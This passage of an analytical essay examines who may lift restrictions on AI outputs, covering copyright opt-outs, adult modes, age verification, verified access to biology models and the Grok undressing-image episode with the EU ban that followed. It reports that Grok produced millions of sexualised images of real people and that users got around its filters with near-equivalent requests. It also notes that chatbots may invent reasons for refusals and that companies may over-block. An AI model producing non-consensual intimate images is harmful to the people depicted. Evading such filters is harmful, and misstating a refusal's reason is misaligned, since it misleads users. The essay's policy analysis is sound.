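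It seems best to let close relatives refuse on a dead person's behalf, but not authorise what the person clearly rejected while alive. The power to refuse should also weaken with time. A great-grandchild who never met the person knows little more about their wishes than a historian does, and a refusal could prevent the historian from making a film.

### What an owner's silence means

When Sora launched, living people had to opt in before their faces could appear in videos, but a cartoon character could appear unless its owner had objected. Film studios replied that copyright law does not require owners to object in advance. On 3 October 2025, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for faces.

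The choice of default mostly affects people who don't respond. Suppose a developer wants to use works from 1,000 owners. If asked, 150 would agree, 50 would refuse, and 800 would never answer.

| Rule | Works the developer may use | What a silent owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: use requires permission | 150 | Her work stays out |
| Opt-out: use is allowed unless the owner objects | 950 | Nothing |
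| Compulsory licence: use is allowed on payment | 1,000 | A fee that a public body sets |

Opt-in is an ordinary property rule, and a compulsory licence is a liability rule. Opt-out looks like a property rule because the owner can still refuse, but the 800 owners who stay silent get neither control nor money.

An owner who stays silent may not mind, may have died, or may never have heard of the developer. France let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless their authors objected, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2016 that each author must actually be informed first. In 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell digital copies of millions of old books unless the rights holders opted out. He suggested that many of the objections to the settlement would disappear if it became opt-in.

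The argument for an opt-out rule is that asking everyone for permission can be impractical. Calabresi and Melamed observe that when deals are very expensive to make, giving someone an entitlement has almost the same effect as banning its transfer. A few large companies own most of the famous cartoon characters, so opt-in is practical for those. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to Sora, though OpenAI announced the following March that it was closing the app. But a training set may contain photographs by millions of people, many of whom are impossible to find, so requiring permission from each photographer would come close to forbidding the dataset.

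Calabresi and Melamed also suggest that, where nobody is sure who should bear a cost, it should fall on whoever can correct a mistake most cheaply. A film studio can send one letter about its characters, but an illustrator would have to find every developer, learn each one's procedure and list every picture she has made. The developer could set up a single register for far less than thousands of illustrators would spend doing this separately.

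European copyright law has several defaults. Research organisations may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, and the owner can't opt out. Anyone else may do so unless the owner has reserved the right, and for material online the reservation has to be machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer because the reservation in a website's terms of use was written in plain language, which was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021. Reproducing his pictures for users still generally requires permission.

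Opting out of training can come too late, because a model that has already learned from a photograph keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains it. Opting out of Sora did not have this problem, since a video service can add a character to its filter on the day the owner objects. The reservation also protects only one website, while copies of the photograph may appear on many others.

### A compulsory licence for a face

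American copyright law has had a compulsory licence for songs since 1909. Once a songwriter has allowed a recording of a song to be released, anyone may record their own version by paying a rate set by public officials, now about 13 cents a copy. A cover may not change the song's basic melody or fundamental character, but the songwriter cannot otherwise refuse it, even if he is a pacifist and thinks the band glorifies war.

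This tests the view that only the amount of harm matters. Suppose the pacifist is as upset by the cover as the actor would be by an advertisement that shows her drinking beer, and both uses have the same market value. Most people accept the licence for songs, but few would accept a law that let any brewery use the actor's face for a fee set by a board. The reason for a restriction therefore seems to affect who may lift it more than how hard it should be to defeat.

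A consequentialist could reasonably defend having two rules by arguing that the misuse of a face usually hurts more than a bad cover of a song, and that lawmakers have to write rules for the usual case. But a lawmaker who follows this argument will still look at whether a face or a song was taken, and will rarely measure anyone's distress.

### Adults, children and parents

Feinberg would let an adult lift the restriction on the sex scene for herself, while Devlin would leave that power with the community. A company that lets adults turn on sexual material through an "adult mode" has taken Feinberg's position.

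In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, as part of a policy of treating adults like adults. When people objected, he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". But the company had only promised the feature and was free to change its mind. It postponed the launch to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

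Other companies can also veto content. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment companies that campaigners had lobbied. The games' buyers and makers did not disagree, and no court had found the games obscene. Customers have no vote on a card network's policies, whereas a community that disapproves of a story can change its laws through elections.

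A company that offers an adult mode must also determine which users are adults. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Suppose such a system covers 100 million people, 10 million of them under 18, and misclassifies 5% of minors and 5% of adults. It would let in 500,000 children and ask 4.5 million adults for proof of age. A stricter test would let in fewer children but ask more adults for proof.

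In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court called the burden of age verification on adults incidental, but it isn't trivial. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. An adult who has to submit such documents to lift a restriction and read a story takes the same risk.

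Children can't lift the restriction for themselves, but their parents sometimes can. The New York law in *Ginsberg* left parents free to buy the magazines for their children, and the court counted this in the law's favour. ChatGPT's parental controls similarly let a parent, but not the teenager, switch off the extra content limits on the teenager's account. Parents have this power because they are responsible for the child, so they can't permit anything that would make the child a victim, such as a sexual image of the child.

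### What a verified biologist can ask

Developers have started using verified access to control who gets help with dangerous biology. One example is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built this version from its general model GPT-5.5 but trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's main safeguard is choosing which customers get access.

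OpenAI's *Request access* limits approval to organisations doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It also asks for procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. Whoever submits the form must show a government identity document. OpenAI separately verifies the businesses that apply and screens them for compliance. An approved organisation then chooses its own users, each of whom must have a legitimate need for the model.

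GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But it runs without the automated monitors that OpenAI uses to block dangerous answers as they appear on its widely available models. OpenAI instead looks for signs of misuse with classifiers, account data and, in some cases, specialist reviewers, and it can restrict or revoke access. Researchers therefore face far fewer interruptions, but a dishonest insider who gets past the model's own refusals may get an answer before OpenAI closes his account. OpenAI would at least know which organisation he worked for, which should be a stronger deterrent if he fears prison.

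According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approval now comes at two levels. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading the literature, analysing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery approval needs a further review to get Research approval. Both levels cover internal work only, so a company can't build the model into a product for its customers.

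SecureBio draws a similar line by subject in its BioTIER test. The middle category covers potentially risky topics that verified researchers should get help with but ordinary users should not. The top category is a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio wants to restrict without a similar exception for researchers. Similarly, states that joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never "in any circumstances" to develop biological weapons, but they may work with dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes. Only the restriction on the top category is inalienable in the strict sense, since not even a state may lift it.

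Verified access to the middle category rests on a judgment of risk, not on consent. When OpenAI approves a laboratory, it has only judged that the laboratory is unlikely to start an epidemic. None of the people an epidemic would kill has agreed to anything. The actor can consent for herself, and once she signs a release, the beer picture no longer wrongs her, however unflattering it is. She can agree on a whim or because she likes the beer, but whoever approves a laboratory needs good reasons, which other people are entitled to examine.

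The argument that nobody can accept a risk for everyone else therefore doesn't rule out all risky research, or driving. We let people drive without asking every pedestrian, because public rules keep the risk low and most people benefit from the arrangement. Vaccine research can be justified in the same way if somebody with proper authority sets the rules.

### Who authorises the company

At present, the company that develops a model largely decides who may lift its restrictions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI also sells. The company ended the trial period in September 2026, and its published prices took effect on 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI has good reasons to be careful, since a disaster traced to its model could ruin it, but it earns money only from the customers it approves.

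Competition makes this worse, as in the unilateralist's curse. A bogus laboratory with a 10% chance of fooling any one company has about a 41% chance of fooling at least one of five, if their mistakes are independent. The companies could share their refusals, but then a single mistaken refusal might lock an honest laboratory out of all five.

Institutions know their scientists better than any AI company can, which is a good reason to let them choose individual users, but they can still misjudge people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the credentials that a verification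 system would check for.

Governments already license access to dangerous organisms. In the United States, a laboratory that holds certain pathogens and toxins must register, and the FBI checks each person who will handle them. A public body can consult intelligence files, answer to a legislature and offer an appeal. But states have run the largest biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate route for governments, open to selected agencies of the United States and its allies with approved missions in public health and biodefence, which means that a private company helps decide which governments count as defenders.

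The best arrangement is probably for legislation to set the criteria and give refused applicants an independent appeal, while companies carry out the checks. Institutions would choose their users and lose access if they chose carelessly. No one would have to trust any of these bodies completely. An international standard would be better still, because a national one leaves foreign researchers dependent on another country's officials, but agreeing on one would take much longer.

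### Good scientists at obscure institutions

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the ordinary safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial aims, but it offers relief only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A university with a legal department, a biosafety office and an existing OpenAI contract can meet these conditions easily, but a small laboratory that works just as carefully may have none of the three.

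OpenAI has widened access since GPT-Rosalind came out. Its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from October 2026, announced sponsored access for eligible laboratories at American universities. Laboratories elsewhere can apply if their organisation has a suitable commercial agreement. The biodefence programme takes qualified applicants from any country and pays for their access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations a way to use OpenAI's general models for biology. All of these routes are for organisations, so an independent scientist has to join an organisation to use them.

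Researchers without access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lose some quality, since it scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work and the general GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Refusals probably matter more than this difference to someone whose whole subject is a dangerous pathogen. People outside the famous institutions are often the first to see a new threat. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa first reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and a university laboratory in either country would not qualify for the academic plan.

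Calabresi and Melamed point out that whoever receives an entitlement becomes richer by it. A rule that favours established institutions similarly makes them more productive and strengthens their case the next time they apply. The best argument for relying on reputation is that it is easy to check, but a company can also check the project. It could accept a reference from a regional biosafety association, or give a new laboratory access to a few topics under close monitoring and extend that access after some months without problems.

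A developer that controls access to a tool by withholding its code cannot be sure that only approved users will have its capabilities. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents training data and limited descriptions of three specialised biology tools. The agents matched or came close to the originals on two of the tools, but none clearly succeeded on the most complex one.

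### Ways to test these powers

Some of these disagreements would narrow with better evidence. Researchers could inform the choice between opt-in and opt-out by tracing a random sample of owners who never replied and asking what they would have wanted. If 90% did not mind, an opt-out rule would match their wishes far better than an opt-in rule. If most objected, the usual defence of opt-out would fail. People could also record during their lifetime whether anyone may imitate them after death, much as they register as organ donors, so that their heirs would have less to guess.

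Verified access can be tested experimentally. With the companies' agreement, an independent auditor could submit pairs of applications that describe the same project and the same precautions, one from a famous university and one from an obscure one. If approval rates differed widely, the decisions would depend mostly on reputation. The auditor could also apply on behalf of invented laboratories, using forged papers, and count the approvals. A company that approved many of them would have a weak claim to sole control over access, as would a government agency that did no better and took a year to decide. Companies could publish how many applicants they refuse from each country and how often they later revoke an approval.

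Evidence that nearly every silent owner is content would not persuade someone who thinks that silence is never permission, because that person believes the owner has a right to be asked. The best evidence on whether most people share that view would come from pairs of cases like the song and the face, which involve the same loss but different kinds of claim. If people who thought carefully about many such pairs would let officials set a price for the song but never for the face, the reason for a restriction would determine who may lift it. If they came to treat the two alike once they were convinced that the harm was equal, Kaplow and Shavell would be right to regard consent as a proxy.

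## When several reasons apply to the same output

A sexual image of a real person may wrong her, offend a community and, if it shows her as a film character, infringe a studio's copyright. These objections call for different restrictions, so a company that deals with one may do nothing about the others. This happened on the social network X in early 2026, after users began using its chatbot, Grok, to create images of real people undressed.

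### Three million images in eleven days

X users could reply to someone's photograph by asking Grok's account to, for example, "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. People had been doing this since at least May 2025, but it became a craze on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

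They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 65% as sexualised, which suggests about three million such images of men, women and children.

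Neither figure is a count of illegal images. The CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The scale is still extraordinary compared with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

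On 8 January, X let only paying users request images from Grok's public account, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. A week later it said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and it blocked some requests only in certain countries. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. Both limited image generation to subscribers in March, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

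### The regulators' response

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon did the same. All three had restored access by 1 February. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, who searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider investigation. The prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law.

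Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). In January, the British government said it would bring into force a law against creating such images and would ban nudification apps, which make people in photographs appear naked.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that X's three annual risk assessments never mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, but that was for deceptive blue check marks, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows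 to defend its stand against X*.

### Why the first restrictions missed the point

X's restrictions make the most sense as a response to indecency. Communities disagree about sexual images, so a company can reasonably block a request in Jakarta and allow it in Amsterdam. Charging for the tool keeps out many children. Moving the pictures from a public feed to a private app spares people who don't want to see them, which matters a good deal on Feinberg's account of offence.

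None of this answers a woman who objects because a stranger has digitally undressed her in a photograph. It makes no difference to her which country he lives in. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* points out that someone abroad can make a fake of a person in Britain and it can be circulating in Britain within minutes. Paying for a subscription doesn't give him her permission. Even under a liability rule, the money would go to her, but here it went to the company. And if Benn is right that making a sexual image of someone requires her consent, making one without it in a private app wrongs her too.

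People who consider only harm can give X some credit, because the paywall prevented many pictures and paying users are easier to trace. But they would also ask why X did not refuse the requests altogether from the start.

### Regulating the capability

Just Security argues that internet law has mostly assumed that users create content and platforms carry it, so it relies on platforms to remove illegal posts and punish the users responsible. But Grok made the pictures itself. Removing them one at a time leaves it able to make more, and the work grows with the number of pictures. Removal can also be slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

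The article therefore argues that regulators should restrict the capability as well as the content, and should treat a product as defective if a simple request reliably produces unlawful images. Regulators can act quickly where people already agree that the content is wrong, as with fake intimate images and sexual images of children, because they only have to decide whether a company may offer the capability without adequate controls.

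European legislators accepted much of this argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban certain systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), it covers any system intended for this purpose. It also covers any system from which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

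The final text of this law is more flexible than Euronews (2026) suggested when it described the agreement behind the law as requiring developers to build permanent safety blocks into their core software. Under that text, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images, and the suggested safeguards include filters and abuse detection as well as cleaning the training data. Suppression can therefore be enough, but it may not be for an open-weight model whose only safeguard is a separate filter, because deleting a filter is hardly a significant technical modification.

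The ban would probably have missed many of the pictures that made Grok notorious, because it does not apply if the intimate parts are covered. A realistic picture of the teacher in a bikini, for example, falls outside it. Canadian legislators went a little further in April by amending a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images, but they voted down a broader proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating scenes. Enforcement has barely begun. On 3 December, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

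### Tools with many lawful uses

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning could justify restricting almost any general-purpose tool. Just Security itself suggests that regulators might next look at models that can write malware, impersonate people, produce targeted disinformation or explain how to make dangerous substances. It argues that having good uses doesn't exempt these abilities from restriction, since explosives also have legitimate uses and we don't allow them in consumer products.

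But many more people need software that can edit a photograph of a person than need explosives. People can agree that an output is wrong without knowing how many lawful outputs depend on the same ability. They also disagree about what counts as disinformation, as they would about the fake speech by the governor, whereas the wrong of intimate fakes is settled. The argument works best for cases like undressing people in uploaded photographs, where people agree about the wrong and a restriction can prevent it without blocking much else.

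EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that even this narrow ban could affect sex workers, sexual health information and security testing. It also objects to holding developers liable merely because someone can trick or adapt a general-purpose system. AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked legislators to limit liability to systems without adequate safeguards, and the final text largely does so. But a cautious company may block more than the law requires, because it would lose much less by blocking a lawful nude image than by paying a fine of 7% of turnover.

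### When the reasons agree

Sexual images of children are the simplest case of overlapping reasons. A child cannot consent to such an image, and a parent cannot consent for her. The image can also do her lasting harm, and almost every community finds it indecent. So the EU's ban on systems that produce this material has no exception for consent.

If the child is invented, only some of the reasons apply, because no real child has been depicted without consent. After *Ashcroft*, the legality of such pictures in the United States depends largely on whether they are obscene, but the EU regulation covers wholly synthetic material because such material may normalise sexual violence against children.

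Even this restriction may need an exception. A developer may commit a crime by testing whether its model can produce such images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out these tests. A public body trying to protect children would grant the authorisation, so nobody would be waiving a child's rights on her behalf.

### An actor in a studio's costume

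Suppose the brewery wants the actor to hold a beer while dressed as the superhero she played in a film. She controls the commercial use of her face and the studio owns the character, so the brewery needs permission from both. It can show her in ordinary clothes with only her permission, or put the costume on an invented person with only the studio's.

A federal appeals court considered a similar dispute in *Wendt v. Host International* (1997). Host had opened airport bars based on the television comedy *Cheers*, with the studio's permission, and installed two robots that resembled regular customers from the show. The actors who had played those customers sued. The court let their case go to trial because an actor who plays a character does not give up control over the commercial use of his own likeness. Disney's 2025 agreement with OpenAI made the same distinction by licensing characters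 for Sora but not the faces or voices of the actors who had played them.

The two permissions can also stop being necessary at different times. If the costume enters the public domain, the brewery no longer needs the studio's agreement, but it still needs the actor's.

### A woman's own picture

In the last case, an adult uploads a photograph of herself and asks for an explicit version. She has consented. If she also took the photograph, nobody else has a property claim, and the only remaining objection is that the result is indecent.

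A developer may still have a good reason to refuse, because it can't tell whether the user is the person in the photograph. The EU regulation requires systems intended for such images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. Sora's recorded clip is one possible method, though people have fooled it. A leak of identity checks stored alongside explicit pictures would also be very damaging, so a company could reasonably decide not to hold such records.

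If the company verifies her consent and still refuses, it can no longer claim to be protecting her. It may think such pictures are indecent or bad for business, and it is usually free to refuse for either reason.

### Rules for combining the reasons

Applying the strictest restriction that any of the reasons supports gives the right result for images of children. But a restriction can be strict in several respects, and combining the strictest version of each can produce one that no reason supports. If the reason is consent, a restriction on intimate images should be very hard to defeat, but the woman depicted can lift it for her own picture. If the reason is decency, the community may stop her from lifting it, but it doesn't matter much if a determined adult gets around the filter. Combining the stricter parts of the two gives a restriction that is almost impossible to defeat and that she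 cannot lift, which neither reason justifies.

Another rule would require everyone with a claim to waive it. This suits the superhero advertisement, but permission becomes harder to get as the number of people grows. If a scene shows ten actors and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 35%. The rule would also let the studio veto a lawful parody, which needs no permission. And it fails when no individual can waive the reason for withholding the output. If the actor and the studio both approve a scene in which the superhero correctly explains how to make a virus more contagious, the explanation is still as dangerous as it would be in a chatbot's answer.

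A developer could instead enforce each restriction separately, with its own exceptions and level of protection, and allow the output only if no restriction still applies. Both signatures would then permit the costume but not the recipe, and a parody would not need the studio's signature.

This rule has problems too. Suppose a filter that blocks some innocent requests is justified only if a bad picture does more than 100 times as much harm as an innocent one does good. If a typical bad picture does 60 times as much harm to an actor and another 60 times as much to a studio, neither harm justifies the filter alone, but together they do. Mistakes also add up, so four filters that each wrongly block 1% of innocent requests will together block almost 4% if their mistakes are independent.

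Separate filters can also miss a wrong that arises only from combining a particular person with particular clothing. One filter may allow the teacher's face because she is fully dressed in most pictures, and another may allow swimwear because it isn't explicit. A pupil can then generate an image of her in a tiny bikini without triggering either filter. The leotard images from Grok show how easily a user can find such gaps.

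Enforcing each restriction separately still seems the best starting point, because a developer can correct its faults. The developer can add up the harms before deciding whether a filter is worthwhile, and can treat sexualised pictures of real people as a separate target. The other two rules are harder to fix because a developer who follows them loses track of who objects and what would satisfy each objector.

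### Calling everything safety

Companies often describe restrictions of all kinds as safety measures. The term fits a refusal to help make a virus, but it fits less well when a company withholds a sex scene because advertisers dislike it, or limits access to a model to protect its revenue. Commercial reasons can be legitimate, but they call for different evidence than safety does. A company that cites safety should be able to say who might get hurt and how, while one that cites its brand only has to know what its customers want.

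A false reason also misleads people about how to get the restriction lifted. A novelist who is told that her love scene is unsafe may waste time explaining that it will not hurt anyone. If she is told this often enough, she may also stop taking the word "unsafe" seriously when a request really is dangerous.

One way to test a stated reason is to see what lifts the restriction. If a company says it refuses to undress people because they haven't consented, reliable proof of consent should make a difference. If payment makes a difference instead, consent was not the reason. X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but its first change failed this test because it reserved the tool for subscribers. The British prime minister's office complained that this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

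Governments can misstate their reasons as well. EDRi warned against using the nudification ban to present a package of amendments as protecting people's rights when the package weakens other parts of the AI Act.

### Should a refusal give its reason?

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they have removed a post, including the law or the contract term it broke. That duty covers what users post, so it doesn't obviously apply when a chatbot declines a request, but it would help if companies explained those refusals too. A brewery told that it needs the actor's permission could ask her for a release. An adult could prove her age, and a vaccine researcher could apply for verified access. Outsiders could also check whether a company applies its stated reasons consistently.

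When several reasons apply, the company should give all of them. Otherwise the brewery may pay the actor for a release and only then find out that it also needs the studio's permission.

A detailed explanation of why a request was blocked can show an attacker exactly which phrase to change to get past the filter. The developer can avoid most of this risk by giving only the general reason, such as restricted biology. The explanation may also be wrong. If a separate filter blocks a request, the chatbot may not have access to the reason, and it may invent a plausible one when the user asks. The explanation should therefore come from the program that blocked the request. If that program can't distinguish a consent problem from a decency problem, the company should say that an automated check stopped the request and offer a way to appeal.
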